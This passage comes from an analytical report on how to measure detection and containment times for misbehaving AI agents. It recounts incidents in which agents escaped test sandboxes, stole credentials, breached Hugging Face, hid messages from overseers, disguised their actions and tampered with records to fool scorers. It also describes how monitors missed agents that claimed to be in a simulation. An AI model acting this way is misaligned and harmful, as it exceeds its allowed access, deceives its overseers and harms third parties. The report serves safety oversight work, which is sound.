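The cases also support the sceptics' complaint about comparing organisations by detection time. OpenAI's longest recorded detection time, 69 days, is much shorter than Anthropic's, which is at least six months. But OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in May, June and early July, while Anthropic found its incidents because it chose to search for them. Another developer that had never searched its records would look better than both. Average detection times would be no more reliable than the freight company's, because each developer had so few incidents.

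Both companies have also tried something close to a planted test by running their monitors on records of the incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that checks the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because Claude repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A detection time would not have revealed that weakness.

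OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the agents had reached the internet three days before the breach, so the alert could still have come nearly two days after that. OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so the monitoring should do well on it, and new incidents would be a harder test.

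Replaying old records also can't show what people would do. In June the monitor worked, but the on-call staff decided to let the run continue. OpenAI has since set 30-minute goals for notifying staff and for deciding whether to pause an activity, though only a planted test that involves the staff would show whether they make better decisions now. The company plans to add tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work. Staging a harmless version of the June activity without warning the on-call team would also be useful.

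Almost all the dates come from the companies. METR's staff spent six days at OpenAI, but their review didn't cover the company's own investigation, and they saw only one transcript from before the package service was rebuilt in July. They therefore didn't check when the internal team noticed the message board or what the on-call staff decided in June. OpenAI's account of those events is fairly credible because it makes the company look worse. Its records of what the agents did may be less complete. METR estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts it examined contained actions that agents had disguised, though only in small experiments, and it couldn't rule out that agents had deleted some records. OpenAI found no tampering that affected the logs its monitors see.

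METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. This may provide a better check on the dates.

All these incidents happened in training or testing, often with reduced safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often a company like the freight company should expect similar incidents. In one of OpenAI's experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise other systems when given the instructions and software that come with ChatGPT. If the same holds in ordinary use, serious incidents will be much rarer there.

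## What containment time means when agents act quickly

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitor raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. That five and a half hours is far shorter than the 64 days that organisations in IBM's study took, on average, to contain a breach. According to OpenAI, though, its agents read 956 stored passwords and keys at 14:43, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. They took full control of the machine that hosted the package service at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48.

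Whether five and a half hours is fast depends on how soon the agents can do harm.

### Response time and time to harm

An organisation prevents a particular harm only if it finishes responding before the harm happens:

time to detect + time to contain < time to harm

The freight company's agent exposed the salary records 5 days after entering the payroll database, and the company took 15 days to detect and contain the incident. If the company had taken 6 days, it could have reported a 60% improvement, but the agent would still have exposed the records. The faster response would have helped somewhat, because the contractor could have read them for only 1 day instead of 10.

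A simple model shows when a faster response prevents more harm. Suppose an undisturbed agent is equally likely to do harm at any moment, and takes a time H on average. A response that takes a time R from the start of the incident comes before the harm in this share of cases:

e^(−R/H)

| Average time to harm | Harm prevented by a 60-minute response | Harm prevented by a 30-minute response |
|---|---|---|
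| 5 days | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 37% | 61% |
| 1 minute | Almost none | Almost none |

Halving the response time makes a big difference only in the middle row. If harm takes days, responding within an hour is already quick enough. If it takes a minute, the company has to block the action beforehand, because no human can respond in time.

A single intrusion can include harms from more than one row. At 04:35 on 11 July, one of OpenAI's agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. OpenAI's timeline shows how long the consequences took:

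- 29 minutes until stolen Hugging Face credentials appeared on the agents' message board
- 11.5 hours until an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server
- 44 hours until agents downloaded private source code

A team that responded within an hour would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but it could still have prevented the rest by cancelling them.

### How fast attackers and agents move

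Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then hand access to another group, which steals data or deploys ransomware. In Mandiant's investigations, the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. He advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a serious attack may follow.

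The 22 seconds measure how quickly attackers hand off access, not how long a defender has to respond. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a case in which about 70 minutes passed between the infection and the second group's first hands-on activity. That group later destroyed backups and deployed ransomware. Hand-offs occurred in only 9% of the 2025 investigations. The 22-second figure is good evidence that a team can no longer leave a minor alert for hours, but it doesn't show that most attacks do their damage in seconds. The hand-off time fell because criminals arranged their work differently, so it doesn't measure AI's speed either.

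The attack on Hugging Face gives a better idea of how fast agents work. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 recovered actions. They run from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or nearly 108 hours:

17,613 ÷ 107.8 ≈ 163 actions an hour

That is one action every 22 seconds, which happens to match Mandiant's hand-off time. The pace varied a lot. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the agents took 1,135 actions on 10 July and 7,677 (about 320 an hour) the next day.

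METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, so these rates are for the whole group, not for each agent. They also include only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Even so, if a team had needed an hour to respond on 11 July, the agents would have taken roughly 320 more actions in that time.

Counting actions also has a weakness, because most actions do little harm. The single upload that exposed Hugging Face's credentials mattered more than hundreds of other actions that day. An hour's delay is fairly harmless if the next 320 actions are all failed attempts to guess a file name, but dangerous if one of them is like that upload.

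### OpenAI's 30-minute goals

In August, OpenAI set itself two time limits for dealing with misbehaving agents in training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes them:

- The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces concerning activity.
- If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

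If the second period begins when the first ends, up to an hour can pass between the monitor's finding and the pause. If the goals had applied to the alert on 19 July and staff had met them, the agents would have stopped by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the 956 passwords and keys. On 11 July, an hour's delay would have been too long to keep Hugging Face's credentials off the message board, even if a monitor had detected the malicious dataset as soon as an agent uploaded it.

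The first clock starts only once a monitor has flagged something. If agents spend two weeks on a message board and no monitor flags it, OpenAI can still meet both goals. The goals therefore limit how long staff take to handle a warning, but not how long agents can misbehave before there is one.

OpenAI has tried to shorten that earlier period by other means. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The system covers all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

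### Timing detection in steps

One way to account for agents working at different speeds is to time detection in steps, where a step is a single action such as running a command. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents. AI models wrote its 9,429 records of agents at work, based on 127 incident patterns. In some records the agent goes rogue, meaning it departs from its task in a way that causes or risks harm. Reviewers with security backgrounds checked the step at which this begins.

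The main test used 216 records, half of them rogue, from patterns that had played no part in developing the detectors. Each detector read one step at a time, before the agent carried it out. Felicia and colleagues then calculated an early intervention rate:

early intervention rate = (rogue runs first flagged at the first rogue step or up to three steps later) ÷ (rogue runs flagged at any step)

| Detector | Rogue runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmless runs flagged | All rogue runs flagged in time (approximate) |
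|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 0.23 | 78% | 20% |
| 23 kinds of behavioural rule | 24% | 0.08 | 25% | 2% |
| AI model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 0.89 | 6% | 85% |
| Text patterns, then the AI model | 76% | 0.40 | 44% | 30% |

The detector that looked for text patterns flagged 86% of the rogue runs, but its timing was no better than chance. Flagging every run at a random step would give an early intervention rate of 0.24. On average, the detector's first alert came 5 steps before the agent did anything wrong, because ordinary code often contains commands that look suspicious.

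A conventional average would make this detector look excellent, with a mean time to detect of minus 5 steps. A company that recorded early alerts as zero could advertise instant detection. In both cases, the detector looks fast because it raised false alarms on agents that later happened to misbehave.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to overseeing agents in real time. That goes further than their evidence, which covers two rule-based detectors and one combination. They also counted only each detector's first alert. If the text patterns raised a false alarm at step 3 and a correct alert at step 8, the second didn't count, although an analyst who dismissed the first might have acted on it. Real logs are also messier than records written by a model, so the AI detector may do worse in practice. Still, the gap between 0.23 and 0.89 is large enough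 that some of it would probably remain in a more realistic test.

The three-step window also requires something that can stop the agent within three steps. A person can do that if the agent pauses for several minutes between actions, but only software can if the agent acts every few seconds.

### Responses that take seconds

The system described in *AIR* responds to incidents without waiting for a person. Its developers write rules in plain language, each with a condition to check and instructions for putting things right. After the agent uses a tool, it checks the relevant rules. If it finds an incident, it follows the instructions, abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future. The paper times these stages separately for three kinds of agent:

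| Kind of agent | Checking | Response | Writing a rule to prevent recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds | 49.3 seconds |
| Simulated household | 8.6 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 94.0 seconds |
| Web browsing | 11.7 seconds | 25.9 seconds | 36.3 seconds |

The system detected more than 90% of incidents, and over 95% of its responses and new rules succeeded. Preventing recurrence took longest for all three kinds of agent, and an ordinary time-to-contain measure would not include it.

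Containing an incident within seconds can still be too slow. The paper classifies 18 of its 25 categories of coding incident as irreversible, including posting sensitive files online. A check that finishes 7 seconds after the upload can't undo it. The new rule might stop the next upload, because it applies to the agent's plans before they become actions, but it can't prevent the harm from the first one.

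The success rates also depend on knowing which risks to look for. Developers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, and when an AI model wrote them instead, detection for coding agents fell to about 85%. The checking time, like OpenAI's first 30 minutes, doesn't begin until something triggers a rule.

Another weakness is that the agent that caused the incident also checks and cleans up after it. That is reasonable for an agent that accidentally copied a file to the wrong folder, but it would be a poor safeguard against agents like some in OpenAI's tests, which tried to tamper with their own records to hide their cheating from the automated scorer.

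### Stopping the process, removing access and removing the cause

Shutting down an agent ends one process, but any password it found may still work for another agent, and whatever led it to misbehave may affect the next one too. The freight company stopped both copies of its agent and removed their access within 3 days, but it kept leaving passwords in shared folders, so it never removed the cause. "Contained in 3 days" is accurate, but a director could easily take it to mean the problem was over.

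Hugging Face reported these jobs separately. It closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their foothold from its servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

Removing access is often the slowest of these jobs, because responders first have to work out what the agents touched. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked its requests, because they couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the company had to switch to a model on its own servers. It now advises others to have one ready before an incident, which seems sensible for any organisation that plans to respond quickly with AI.

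OpenAI's repair in early July shows that a fast containment time can mean little. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt package service running by 01:16 the next morning. Measured to that point, containment took less than five and a half hours. The fix seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new service failed on 6 July.

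At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same software. That afternoon they started a new message board, hiding their messages in folder names rather than in files.

OpenAI's new package service closed one route but didn't remove the reasons agents had for using it. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded the model behind most of the July activity for getting around restrictions.

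Access can outlast the agent that obtained it. On 13 July, agents stole a key that let them create administrator credentials for the package service. Six days later, agents running a different model in a separate test found the key material in files the earlier agents had left, and also made themselves administrators. OpenAI hadn't noticed the theft, so it had no reason to replace the key, and ending the earlier test would not have prevented the later agents from using it.

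The containment time for the July intrusion depends heavily on which of these jobs counts as the end:

| End of containment | Time since the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|
| Responders begin stopping the test runs | 5.6 hours |
| Responders delete the administrator account that agents created that day | 12.9 hours |
| OpenAI's teams report shutting down all work with the model family | About 4 days |
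| OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had overlooked | About 10 days |

The later dates partly reflect caution, since OpenAI doesn't say the overlooked version was doing anything wrong. Removing the cause takes even longer, and OpenAI was still changing how it trains and tests its models when it published its report.

A company could report containment times more honestly by keeping each incident provisional for, say, 30 days. If the same kind of activity returned within that period, the company would reopen the incident and measure containment time from the original detection. Under this rule, OpenAI's containment time for the early July incident would be at least two weeks instead of five and a half hours. Agents used a new flaw the second time, which some people could fairly classify as a new incident, but for judging oversight it seems more important that agents were back on the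 internet and a message board.

### False alarms and the authority to stop

Quick containment requires someone who is both allowed and willing to stop the agent. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff saw the warning and advised that the run could continue. Under the new rule, they would have to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false. This shift in the burden of proof is a bigger change than the 30 minutes.

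The rule still leaves room for delay, because staff who are reluctant to interrupt an expensive run can declare an alert false after 29 minutes. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown when nobody answers a page, tools to stop every run of a given type at once, and clearer rules about who may pause an activity and who may restart it. The need for such tools was clear in July, when responders began stopping ExploitGym on the 19th but didn't fully block new runs until the 20th.

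Stopping can be expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports outside estimates that the computing power for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. Staff who halt a large run because of a false alarm will have to explain it, but they may never be asked about an alert they wrongly dismissed. Unless managers accept some false alarms in advance, staff have good reason to wait for more evidence.

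The share of alerts that are real depends on how common real incidents are. The AI detector in *StepShield* flagged 5.6% of harmless runs. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of its alerts would be real if 8.1% of runs were rogue. Anthropic's search in July found problems far less often, in about one run in 23,500. At that rate, only about one alert in 1,400 would be real. The two sets of runs are very different, so this is only an illustration.

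Suppose the freight company's agents complete 1,000 runs a day and it uses this detector. It would get about 56 false alarms a day, and checking them at 30 minutes each would take 28 hours of work, more than three full-time analysts could do. If the company applied OpenAI's rule to every alert, it would pause many agents only because nobody had time to check the alerts. Alternatively, its analysts would learn to clear alerts without reading them, which would make its response times look excellent.

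A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms. One version that Felicia and colleagues tested, using the model o4-mini, flagged only 0.9% of harmless runs, or about 9 a day at the freight company, but it caught 88% of rogue runs instead of 95%.

Whether to pause on an alert depends on the chance p that it is real, the cost of pausing C, and the harm H that a pause would prevent if it is. Pausing is worthwhile on average when:

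p > C ÷ H

If pausing the invoice agent costs the freight company $200 in late payments and staff time, and stopping a real incident saves $50,000, the company should pause whenever the chance that an alert is real exceeds 0.4%, or one in 250. With one real incident in 23,500 runs, only one in 1,400 of the first detector's alerts is real, too few to justify pausing on each one. About one in 240 of the stricter detector's alerts is real, which is barely enough to justify an automatic pause. The number of false alarms can therefore determine whether responding in seconds makes financial sense for a company.

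Pausing is also much less disruptive if staff can resume the work afterwards without losing anything. The freight company could hold the agent's next payment and suspend its access to other systems while an analyst looks at the alert. A supplier won't mind being paid an hour late. The company should require approval beforehand for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending salary records to an outsider, because even a very quick response would come too late.

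The freight company also needs to decide in advance who can stop its agents. Its analyst recognised the payroll incident on 16 March but didn't shut down the first agent until the next day, after telling the payroll manager. If the analyst was waiting for permission, a faster monitor wouldn't have removed that delay. The company could let whoever is on call pause any agent at any hour without asking, and let the payroll manager decide when the agent can restart.
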